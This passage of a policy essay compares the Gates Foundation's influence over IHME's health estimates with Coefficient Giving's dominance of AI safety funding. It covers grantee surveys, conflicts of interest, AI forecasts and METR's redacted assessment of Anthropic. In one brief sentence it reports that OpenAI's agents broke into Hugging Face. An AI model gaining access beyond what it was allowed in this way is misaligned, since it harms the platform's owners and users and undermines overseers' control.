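A former IHME employee told The Nation that the foundation regularly asked for charts for Gates's presentations, and that whole teams dropped their other work to make them. This is easy to believe. It means the foundation could have its requests handled first, but making charts doesn't change the estimates they show.

The employee also made the much more serious claim that IHME's methods were often "in service of getting the results we wanted" or the story Murray thought the foundation wanted. If so, the foundation may not have had to ask for particular results. But the employee was anonymous, and The Nation gives no example of an estimate that changed for this reason, so other researchers can't check whether such a change had a scientific explanation.

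The most credible criticism of IHME comes from an outside review that its own sponsors, the University of Washington and the Gates Foundation, commissioned in 2012. The evaluators found that IHME was inconsistent about sharing its methods and data sources, and that its resources had created "an unhealthy imbalance in the field". They asked the foundation to make IHME more accountable. The foundation would not tell The Nation whether it had done so.

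Finding more funders would not automatically make IHME more independent. In 2018 Murray announced a unit to serve private companies and told staff that the Gates Foundation strongly supported it. He later signed a three-year, $1.5 million deal with the oil company Chevron. The same month, he published a paper announcing an initiative on the effects of pollution and climate change, without disclosing the deal. The Gates money is at least public, so readers can take it into account.

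### What grantees say in surveys

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American research group, surveys grantees on behalf of foundations and asks, among other things, how much pressure they felt to change their priorities to get a grant. Its *Working with Grantees* analysed 25,749 responses about 175 foundations and found that grantees who felt less pressure tended to have better relationships with their funders. One grantee wished that its programme officer would consider the grantee's goals "instead of insisting that we simply follow theirs or be denied funding".

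Buteau, Glickman and Leiwant (2017), in *Relationships Matter*, analysed newer responses from almost 20,000 grantees of 86 foundations. The amount of pressure depended about equally on the foundation and on the individual programme officer. Grantees of the same foundation can therefore have very different experiences, which is a reason not to generalise from one UNICEF official or one WHO malaria chief.

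The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Eddie and Jules Trump Family Foundation* (2022) reports that grantees of the foundation, a small funder of maths and science teaching in Israel, felt an unusually high and rising level of pressure to change their priorities. One said the foundation forced organisations to run programmes that, from their knowledge of the field, they believed were not good or needed enough.

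More than 90% of the foundation's partners agreed with its goal, but about 40% of its grantees did not agree with the indicator it used to measure success. They rated the clarity of its communication in the top 5% of all funders surveyed, so they knew what the foundation wanted and why, but many were still not convinced. The Center suggested that the foundation listen more or, if its strategy was sound, get better at "selling its ideas".

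Only 52 grantees responded, and those who felt the most pressure also gave the foundation lower ratings on most other questions. Pressure may have damaged the relationship, or grantees who were already unhappy may have been more likely to report pressure.

The Gates Foundation has also surveyed its grantees. Devex's *Gates Foundation Gets Low Rating from Grantees* reports below-average ratings from a survey of 1,544 active grantees in 2008 and 2009. According to Chalkbeat's *Grantees tell Gates Foundation it's not easy to work with* (2010), the foundation's chief executive, Jeff Raikes, publicly acknowledged that many grantees found its goals unclear and felt that it didn't understand theirs. Gates Foundation (2014) reports answers from 2,000 grantees. Only 49% rated it favourably for understanding their strategies, down from 57% a year earlier, but 76% were comfortable approaching it with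 a problem.

That 76% is reassuring about day-to-day work, but a charity comfortable telling its programme officer about a late vaccine shipment may still be afraid to tell a newspaper that IHME's malaria estimate is wrong. The published 2014 results include no question about pressure to change priorities, so they can't show how common the UNICEF official's fear was.

GiveWell sent its first anonymous survey to 55 people at 40 organisations in July 2024. The 32 who answered rated its grant investigations 4.2 out of 5 on average. They complained mainly about uncertain timelines and unclear criteria, and GiveWell's summary doesn't mention pressure. All but two respondents came from organisations that had received a grant, so the survey reveals little about charities that GiveWell turned down.

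Some of the best testimony about pressure on grantees comes from a funder, which has little to gain by inventing it. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* says that grantees don't push back much by default. When staff suggest an activity, a grantee will occasionally propose a large project to do it, or change its plans, even if it has good reasons to think the activity is a bad idea. The staff can describe only the cases they found out about, since in the others the grantee would have seemed to agree.

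### Paying for the measure and being judged by it

Tichenor told The Nation that the Gates Foundation has a conflict of interest, because it finances health programmes and also controls how the world judges their success. Abdi and colleagues make the same argument about the foundation's use of DALYs to choose and evaluate its grants. For example, IHME, which the foundation funds, has estimated that the foundation's vaccination work saved 1.5 million children, and that one of its programmes prevented about 100,000 HIV infections in India. Both figures may be right, but they would be more convincing from an institute without that funding.

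IHME's defenders reply that WHO has conflicts too. Murray told McNeil in 2008 that WHO came under pressure from its member countries and that his institute would be free of it. Mathers confirmed that such pressure existed. But this is mainly an argument for having estimates from both organisations, because their biases differ. A government may want to hide deaths that make it look bad, while a foundation may want its programmes to look effective.

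The foundation also needs accurate numbers to spend its own money well. Tichenor and Sridhar accept that it had a clear interest in independent and robust estimates. This is a good reply when the foundation is deciding which disease to work on, but a weaker one once it has spent a billion dollars on a programme and wants to know whether the programme worked.

The foundation also pays for some of the underlying data. For *Navigating uncertainties of death*, Suwalowska, Kingori and Parker (2023) interviewed 47 people about the tissue sampling described earlier, which a $75 million Gates programme uses to find out why young children die. These samples could show that IHME's modelled estimates are wrong, so the foundation is paying for a check on the institute it funds. But the interviews raised questions about who would own and benefit from the data.

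### Whether global estimates weaken national records

*Strengthening accountability of the global health metrics enterprise* (Shiffman and Shawar, 2020) describes how a good estimate might do harm. A health ministry in a poor country might see a foreign institute use enormous computing power to produce figures for places with almost no data, conclude that its own record-keeping isn't worth the money, and so keep the country dependent on the foreign estimates. Max Parkin, who used to work on cancer estimates for WHO, told The Nation that IHME's detailed maps give "the impression that everything is known".

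IHME answers that people take a missing estimate to mean there is no problem. A funder that allocates nets by estimated malaria deaths, for example, might send none to a district that has no estimate. That doesn't address the critics' worry, because an estimate could bring nets to the district and also make its missing death records easier to ignore. WHO and IHME stated in their 2018 agreement that estimates are "no replacement for data from strong surveillance systems", but a ministry with a tight budget may still treat them as one.

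There is little evidence that this happens. Shiffman and Shawar say only that global estimates "might be" having this effect, and that any harm is unintended. Many African countries registered few deaths long before IHME existed, and governments have other reasons to neglect registration, which costs money for years before the records become useful. A proper test would compare what countries spent on registration before and after detailed estimates became available, but neither Shiffman and Shawar nor Abdi and colleagues make that comparison.

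Abdi and colleagues want funders to move money from international modelling to national records. This could be a good use of money even if IHME hasn't discouraged anyone from keeping records, because better records would improve IHME's estimates too.

### What is hard to count

Critics also argue that governments and donors neglect what is hard to quantify. Shiffman and Shawar give the example of a child's right to play, which is much harder to measure than breastfeeding and so gets less attention. Abdi and colleagues list chronic pain, gender-based violence and mental health among the problems that DALYs don't capture well.

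Mental health is a poor example, because donors gave it very little money even after researchers had counted the problem. Abdi and colleagues themselves credit burden estimates with drawing attention to mental illness, which had not shown up in death statistics because it mostly disables people without killing them.

The argument is stronger for health systems. A weak referral network is not recorded as a cause of death, so it has no DALYs of its own. Abdi and colleagues cite research from Mozambique, where rapidly growing HIV programmes drew scarce health workers away from ordinary clinics. Maternal and child health suffered, but nobody measured this as part of the programmes. They also point to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where coverage statistics looked adequate until Ebola arrived in 2014 and the health systems could not cope.

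It is less clear that burden estimates were to blame. HIV's share of aid has been far larger than its share of the disease burden, so donors who followed the estimates more closely would have given it less. The harm in Mozambique seems to have come more from running a large programme for a single disease and judging it only by its own targets.

### Money, journals and rivals

Shiffman and Shawar argue that the contest over health metrics is uneven, which makes it harder for critics to get errors corrected. IHME has hundreds of millions of dollars from the Gates Foundation and publishes regularly in *The Lancet*, while many of its critics have little funding and write for anthropology and sociology journals that few health officials read. Numbers are also easier to use than a long account of one village. *The Lancet* benefits too, because other researchers cite GBD papers heavily, which raises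 the journal's standing.

Shiffman and Shawar published this argument in *The Lancet*, so the journal does print criticism of itself. They received some funding from the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropy of another billionaire, George Soros. More than 170 scholars and advocates signed a letter to *The Lancet* criticizing the assumptions behind IHME's 2020 population forecast, but the journal had still not published it when The Nation's article appeared.

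The ties between IHME and *The Lancet* go beyond publishing. In 2019 the journal's editor, Richard Horton, accepted IHME's $100,000 Roux Prize after Murray nominated him. An IHME employee asked in an internal email how staff should respond when critics accused them of "buying our way into the Lancet". Horton said that IHME's board, which he saw as independent of the institute, had made the award. Even so, an editor who accepts a large prize from an organisation whose papers he publishes can expect people to question his judgment.

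IHME says that other estimates exist for nearly everything it publishes, and Horton notes that *The Lancet* prints some of them. This is a good answer to the claim that IHME has a monopoly, at least for major causes of death such as malaria, but it is less convincing for disability, where WHO took most of its figures from the GBD. IHME has also described itself as "arguably the de facto source for global health accounting".

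Gates says that IHME's free publication of its results "democratizes information". Free results let a district health officer with no journal subscription look up the main causes of death in the country, but they don't let the officer check how IHME calculated the figures. Dinesh Mohan of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi told The Nation that he welcomed IHME's work but wanted more such institutes and more open discussion.

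Critics may need far less money than IHME has. GiveWell found the deworming error by obtaining a spreadsheet, and the Happier Lives Institute tested GiveWell's model by copying it. Access to IHME's adjusted data would probably do more than a few large grants to help critics challenge its estimates.

### From poor countries to rich ones

Abdi and colleagues, three of whom work at a university in Mogadishu, argue that global metrics give institutions in rich countries power over health policy in poor ones. In more than 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, some donors tie payments for health programmes to targets that outsiders chose. Countries at war or with weak governments have the most trouble producing the required data, so they can lose money because they couldn't measure their results. Shiffman and Shawar add that even without any payment, a government may adopt a goal to avoid the shame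 of a low ranking.

Donors, not IHME, set these payment rules, and the same problem would arise if the targets came from WHO. IHME also has thousands of collaborators worldwide, though critics doubt how much influence they have. Giving authority back to a poor country usually means giving it to its government, and a health minister who controls the count of maternal deaths can hide them. Abdi and colleagues want communities and civil society to help design national measures, which might reduce that risk.

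A similar dispute concerns who receives the foundation's money. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, found that 20 organisations shared 65% of the $8.95 billion in health grants the foundation awarded between 1998 and 2007. McCoy told Undark that the overwhelming majority of recipients were in rich countries. Holders of large Gates malaria grants objected in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that the analysis ignored money that recipients passed on. If a university in London received $50 million and sent $40 million of it to clinics in Tanzania, the analysis would count all $50 million as going to Britain. The objectors had an interest in defending their funder, but they also knew where their grants had gone. Their point about the money is fair, though the university would probably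 still decide how the clinics could spend it.

Aid cuts are concentrating power further. Undark reported in 2025 that the Gates Foundation had become WHO's largest funder for the first time, after the United States announced its withdrawal. Lawrence Gostin, a global health law expert, told the magazine that the foundation tends to set the agenda for much of WHO's work because it has so much money, and that some health advocates consider this undemocratic. He added that private donors usually restrict their gifts to particular projects, so their money won't cover shortfalls elsewhere. Youde thinks criticisms of the foundation's accountability are justified, but he would still rather Gates spent the money on health than on superyachts. The foundation plans to close in about twenty years, and IHME will then need another main funder.

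### GiveWell and its largest donor

In *GiveWell*, a series of blog posts on the charity evaluator, Benjamin Hoffman argued that its ties to Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Project created substantial conflicts of interest. GiveWell had started as a guide for ordinary donors. But by the time Hoffman wrote, Good Ventures had more money than all of GiveWell's top charities could use, and GiveWell was advising it on how much to give them.

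Suppose the top charities need $100 million and GiveWell advises Good Ventures to give $50 million. If GiveWell thinks the charities can't use the rest well, other donors should hold back too. But if it wants to save Good Ventures' money for other projects, other donors may have good reason to fill the gap. Hoffman said GiveWell should either make recommendations only from its own point of view, or become part of Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy and tell other donors about the conflict.

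He also accused GiveWell and Open Philanthropy of a double standard. They generally advised against giving a charity more than it could use in the short run, yet in effect they were reserving about $10 billion for Open Philanthropy's future grants. Because Good Ventures could approve or reject each of those grants, he feared that Open Philanthropy's staff would learn to recommend what they could persuade the donor to accept. Hoffman still thought GiveWell's staff were honest and impressive, and he praised its record of reasoning in public.

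Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now announces its own allocations to GiveWell's recommendations. This change, the 2017 split and GiveWell's cap on operating support partly achieve the separation Hoffman wanted, but the two organisations still share board members, and a decision by Coefficient can still move GiveWell's funding bar.

Other critics want people outside GiveWell to have more say in its decisions. GiveWell points to its contest for critics, its grantee survey, its site visits and a Research Council of outside experts. These can improve its decisions, but GiveWell chooses which outsiders to consult and what to do with their advice. None of these outsiders can overrule GiveWell the way the UN expert group overruled WHO's leadership on the index of health coverage. Donors who disagree with GiveWell can give elsewhere, but a family in Ituri that would have preferred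 cash to a bed net can't choose between them.

### Which arguments the testimony supports

The testimony supports the claim that dependence on a funder makes people hold back. A UNICEF official, grantees in Israeli education and Open Philanthropy's own staff all describe this, and they had no obvious reason to tell the same story. The testimony also supports Shiffman and Shawar's claim that the contest is uneven. Evaluators hired by the Gates Foundation had made the same claim eight years earlier.

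The claim that Gates money changed IHME's estimates has much less support. It rests mainly on one anonymous former employee, who gave no example. The grant agreement shows that the foundation had influence over IHME's leadership and publicity but not over its figures. The arguments about national records and hard-to-count problems rest on reasoning and a few country studies. No insider quoted here describes a ministry that gave up on its own records because IHME had estimates.

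However, technical staff at agencies that know the disease well are the people most likely to notice a distorted estimate, and the Gates Foundation funds many of those agencies. If those staff hold back as the UNICEF official did, the lack of testimony about distorted estimates is only weak evidence that there were none.

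## What carries over to AI safety

AI safety has depended on one funder far more than global health has. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the field. Its staff also wrote some of the field's best-known analyses of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, including the biological anchors report, the report on power-seeking AI and the "most important century" posts. Good Ventures supplies most of the money and works closely with Coefficient. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

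Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of this arrangement with IHME's, or an argument against making one. Hoffman's criticism of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy comes closest, but it mostly concerns financial conflicts of interest. Any lessons AI safety takes from global health are therefore inferences, some much better supported than others.

### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the field's main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund is also a small funder, and many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The totals and shares below are based on sums of these figures.

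| | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
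| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

These shares are rough. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient gives to some of the smaller funders. The list also leaves out research inside AI companies and most government money, and including them would lower Coefficient's share. But Coefficient's 2025 figure is probably too low, because it comes from an incomplete public list of grants.

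Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million.

Coefficient's share is falling because the other listed funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026, more than five times what they gave in 2025. Almost a third of that would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Without the foundation's giving, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be about 62%.

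Some of the other money also comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is Coefficient's main funder. SFF used to distribute Jaan Tallinn's money, but in its main 2026 round, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He also helps fund Lightcone Commons, which started this year.

Governments and companies have added smaller sums. Two US government agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for research on understanding and controlling AI. The UK AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of more than £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

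Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

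Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The projection depends on what the shares are worth when their owners sell, and nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety.

### IHME, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy compared

| | IHME | GiveWell | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) |
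|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the numbers? | An outside institute that gets about 60% of its budget from the Gates Foundation | GiveWell's own staff | Its own staff at first, and increasingly outside researchers, some of whom it can fund |
| Who spends by them? | The Gates Foundation, as a starting point; other donors and ministries to varying degrees | GiveWell and the donors who defer to it | Open Philanthropy; other AI safety donors to an unknown degree |
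| Share of the field's money | None, because it makes no grants | About 1% of aid for particular diseases | About 72% of listed philanthropic funding in 2025 and 54% in 2026 |
| Do outcomes test them? | Rarely for deaths that nobody registers; quickly for Covid-19 forecasts | Partly, through trials and follow-up surveys | Within years for what AI can do; hardly at all for the chance of a catastrophe |
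| Do rivals exist? | Yes, WHO and other UN agencies | A few small ones, such as the Happier Lives Institute | Yes, including forecasting panels, surveys of researchers and AI companies |
| Can outsiders rerun the work? | No, because IHME rarely releases its adjusted data | Yes for published models, but not for unpublished reviews | Often for published reports, but not for estimates that use AI companies' private data |

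GiveWell's share is approximate because it compares the $427 million GiveWell directed in its 2025 year with the $34.6 billion of disease-specific aid in 2022.

An estimate of when advanced AI will arrive also affects grants differently from an estimate of malaria death rates. GiveWell can put a new death rate into its model for Chad and see whether a net campaign there is cost-effective enough to fund. A new arrival date for advanced AI affects how much a funder should spend on AI safety overall, and how fast. A funder that expects advanced AI in 2028 has little reason to pay for a five-year doctorate starting now, while one that expects it in 2050 might pay for hundreds. If the date is wrong, the error affects the whole portfolio, and an outsider would struggle to identify a particular grant that it changed.

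Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets across many possible futures, which should limit the damage from one bad estimate. But it also says its leaders have been paying more attention to the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon, and it has put a senior staff member, Claire Zabel, in charge of preparing for that. So expectations about timing influence its work, even if no formula connects them to particular grants.

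### Agreement in a field that one funder helped to build

Telling selection from persuasion is almost certainly hard in AI safety too, and probably harder than in global health. The Gates Foundation entered a field with thousands of established organisations, whereas Open Philanthropy helped create many of the organisations whose agreement one might now want to count as evidence.

In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer project run by a few people with ties to a Stanford student initiative. The project became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains several cohorts a year, each of about 100 people, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some alumni work at the largest AI companies and in government institutes.

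Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and was founded in mid-2024, announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient over two years. It had doubled in size in the previous six months and planned to double again in the next six.

Programmes like these can change the balance of opinion in a field through who applies, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer science students think advanced AI is likely to be dangerous. Half of those 100 apply to a safety programme, as do 2% of the other 900. The programme gets 68 applications, about three-quarters of them from students who were already worried. If it picks participants at random and they go on to work in AI safety, a survey of the field will show that most researchers are worried, although only 10% of the original students were.

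The students might still be right. They may have worried because they had read a good argument, possibly one that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote. But a survey of people who chose this career can't show how convincing everyone else would find the argument.

Coefficient's own chief executive, Berger, offers some evidence that people can be persuaded. He spent most of his time there on global health, and he writes that he initially doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected progress to slow down, but it didn't. He now says that people who expected advanced AI soon have made much more accurate predictions than he has, citing, among other things, measurements by METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

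Berger did not need a grant, so his case resembles that of Gates and the 1993 disease estimates. But the progress itself seems to have moved Berger most. His colleagues' reports had been available for years and evidently left him with doubts. This is one man's recollection in an official letter, but it suggests that the funder's analysis had limited authority even within its own organization.

The longest-serving analysts, including Ajeya Cotra, left in 2025, which provides a possible test of why researchers cited their work. If researchers cited Cotra mainly to please Open Philanthropy, they should cite her new work less, but if her arguments convinced them, her change of employer shouldn't matter much. Nobody appears to have checked. Cotra also sits on the advisory board of an AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, another funder, and will probably stay influential among funders, which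 would make the result less clear.

### What criticism might cost

Grantees in AI safety have the same reason to hold back as the UNICEF official did, and Open Philanthropy's staff have noticed that their grantees rarely challenge them. No one seems to have published a survey of how much pressure AI safety organisations feel, so we can only guess how large the problem is.

The funding figures give some idea of how hard it would be for a grantee to replace a grant it lost by speaking out. Kairos gets about $25 million a year from Coefficient. In 2025, all the other funders on Manifund's list together gave about $157 million, so replacing the Coefficient grant would have taken about a sixth of that. In 2026 it would take about 3% of what they give. Nothing suggests that Kairos has kept quiet about anything, but an organisation of its size would have had almost no other funders to turn to in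 2025 and has at least a few now.

Some critics have done well despite disagreeing with the funder's analysts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, publicly attacked the method behind the biological anchors report and is now one of the fifteen people who recommend grants for Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz helps to fund. But Yudkowsky was already one of the best-known people in the field, so we can infer little from his case about what would happen to a junior researcher paid by Coefficient who wrote the same criticism.

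In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because it found a researcher's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Manifund does not say what the statements were, and there is no sign that they criticised a funder or an estimate. SFF may have had good reasons, but other applicants have learned that they can lose a grant over what they say in public, and some may be more careful than SFF intended.

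### New donors and the same advisers

WHO and the World Bank could reject IHME's numbers because they didn't depend on IHME. A rival forecaster in AI safety would need similar independence. A research group that depends on Coefficient's grants can publish a competing forecast, but it would struggle to continue if Coefficient disliked the forecast and withdrew its funding.

Several newer funders do have separate income. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, says none of them dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026 to a fund for individual researchers and new organisations.

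However, a new donor may still rely on an existing adviser's judgment. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting staff for Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, but that most of this money is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. It expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A recruiting post has reason to overstate the job's importance, but the $30 million figure seems plausible because Manifund counts only 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams, and $1 billion divided among them is about $23 million each.

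Coefficient wants to advise more of these donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented its new name as part of an effort to help more funders, and its partnerships team grew from two people to ten last year. Coefficient's analytic authority will probably shrink if twenty new donors each hire their own analysts, but it could grow if all twenty ask Coefficient what to fund, even if Coefficient's share of the money falls to 20%. Most of GiveWell's donors already leave the choice of charity to its staff.

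The new donors may also start out with views similar to Open Philanthropy's. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money does the most good and that favours AI safety and global health. Open Philanthropy grew out of the same circles. Shared views would make selection harder to detect, because the new donors would choose grantees by much the same criteria as Open Philanthropy without either having influenced the other.

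Money from AI companies creates a different kind of conflict of interest. OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a safety group funded by Coefficient, to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood's main income didn't depend on OpenAI's approval, which made it a more credible investigator. Stan argues that the next wave of such funding will depend on the market value of the companies under investigation. If a donor's fortune is in Anthropic shares, a damaging report about Anthropic could reduce both the donor's wealth and the evaluator's next grant.

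Coefficient has tried to avoid this conflict in its own investments. When it or Good Ventures invests in AI or biosecurity companies, they give the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed net charity. They say this keeps their AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in those companies. This works well for Coefficient, and the charity presumably has no say in AI policy. But an Anthropic employee who hasn't yet given their shares away still has a financial interest in the company.

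AI companies and their shareholders may soon fund much of the research evaluating those companies. This resembles WHO's problem more than IHME's, because the governments that fund WHO want its figures to make them look good. WHO and IHME at least have different biases, so comparing their figures can be informative. By the same reasoning, AI safety would benefit from keeping some large funders whose wealth doesn't come from AI.

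### No counterpart to WHO

Much of the argument about IHME concerned its relationship with WHO, and this part applies poorly to AI safety. WHO has an official duty to compile health statistics, but no international body has had a comparable duty to forecast AI progress or estimate its dangers. Open Philanthropy's staff had no official estimate to compete with when they began publishing on these questions.

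Open Philanthropy's dominance of AI safety funding has a more innocent explanation than critics give for IHME's. IHME's founders wanted to take over a task that another organisation was doing, whereas Open Philanthropy became dominant largely because other philanthropists weren't interested. Funding was still concentrated, but Open Philanthropy didn't have to push anyone aside.

AI safety also has no obvious equivalent to the worry that detailed global estimates discourage poor countries from keeping their own death records. A long report on AI timelines wouldn't make a government stop recording something it used to record.

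AI safety has had nothing like the UN expert group that rejected IHME's index of health coverage. A government that wanted to reject Open Philanthropy's view of AI risk in the 2010s would have had to find its own experts and start from very little. Government institutes now test AI models, which gives them independent evidence about what the models can do. These institutes could become more like WHO, particularly if several governments agreed to use the same measurements, but testing this year's models is a much narrower job than estimating what AI will do in ten years.

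### Forecasts that outsiders can score

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to test than estimates of malaria deaths, and many could be checked soon after they were made. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

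Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

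Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. They benefit when investors think powerful AI is close, yet they were more accurate than people with nothing to gain. IHME's low pneumonia estimate is another reason not to guess the direction of an error from who pays or who profits.

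AI safety has an advantage over global health because funders can learn sooner that an estimate was wrong. A funder that relied on slow forecasts in early 2025 could discover its mistake by 2026, as Berger did, whereas a donor that relied on a wrong malaria death rate for Chad in 2012 might never have found out.

The forecasts that get scored aren't always the ones a funder most needs. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So a forecaster can badly underestimate AI's test scores and still be right about its effects on the economy. Even a perfect record of predicting test scores wouldn't show that a forecaster knows anything about whether AI systems will escape human control.

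A forecast of catastrophe is especially hard to score. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 5% and another puts it at 35%. If 2040 passes without one, the first analyst gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 65%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only about 1.5. A reader who had trusted them equally should then be about 59% confident in the first. If the catastrophe does happen, the scores will come too late to help anyone decide what to fund.

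Forecasters can break the question into smaller ones that can be answered sooner, such as how often a model will disobey an instruction in a given test next year. A good record on these would be a reason to trust a forecaster's view of the larger risk, though not a very strong one, because the smaller questions may leave out whatever eventually goes wrong.

### When companies hold the evidence

AI companies now hold some of the most important evidence about AI progress, and they decide who can see it. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and documents for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

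Anthropic had the right to remove private information before publication. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

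Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs a parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to find out more. A week later Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

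The report still led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though METR's range for the speed-up ran from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's authority comes partly from having seen evidence that its readers can't see. That is the big change since Open Philanthropy's early reports, which an analyst could write largely from public evidence.

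This resembles IHME's trouble with WHO, whose staff wouldn't put their names to results without seeing the data. But IHME's confidential data mostly came from hospitals and governments, and IHME was not measuring itself. Anthropic, by contrast, owned the evidence, was the subject of the assessment and decided what the public could read.

A company that controls access might also be able to influence an evaluator without paying it anything. If METR wants to repeat the assessment next year and needs Anthropic's permission, it has a reason to avoid annoying the company, much as a grantee has a reason to avoid annoying its funder. Nobody has reported that this affected METR's conclusions, and METR was open about the redactions. Independent funding can't remove this kind of dependence, because METR would still need access from Anthropic however much money Coefficient gave it.

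Anthropic's reason for secrecy is also harder to dismiss than IHME's. Anthropic says the information could help other AI developers move faster, which people who worry about AI risk have reason to want to prevent. Publishing hospital records from Chad might embarrass a health ministry or breach patients' privacy, but it wouldn't increase the spread of disease. So the usual demand that researchers publish their data, though good in global health, could sometimes do harm in AI safety.

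Anthropic could instead give a second evaluator the same access and ask it to make its own estimate before seeing METR's. IHME and WHO's experts never completed a similar exercise on pneumonia. A second evaluator would not help the MPs who wanted to read the evidence themselves, but it would at least show whether another team with the same private data also finds that progress has doubled.
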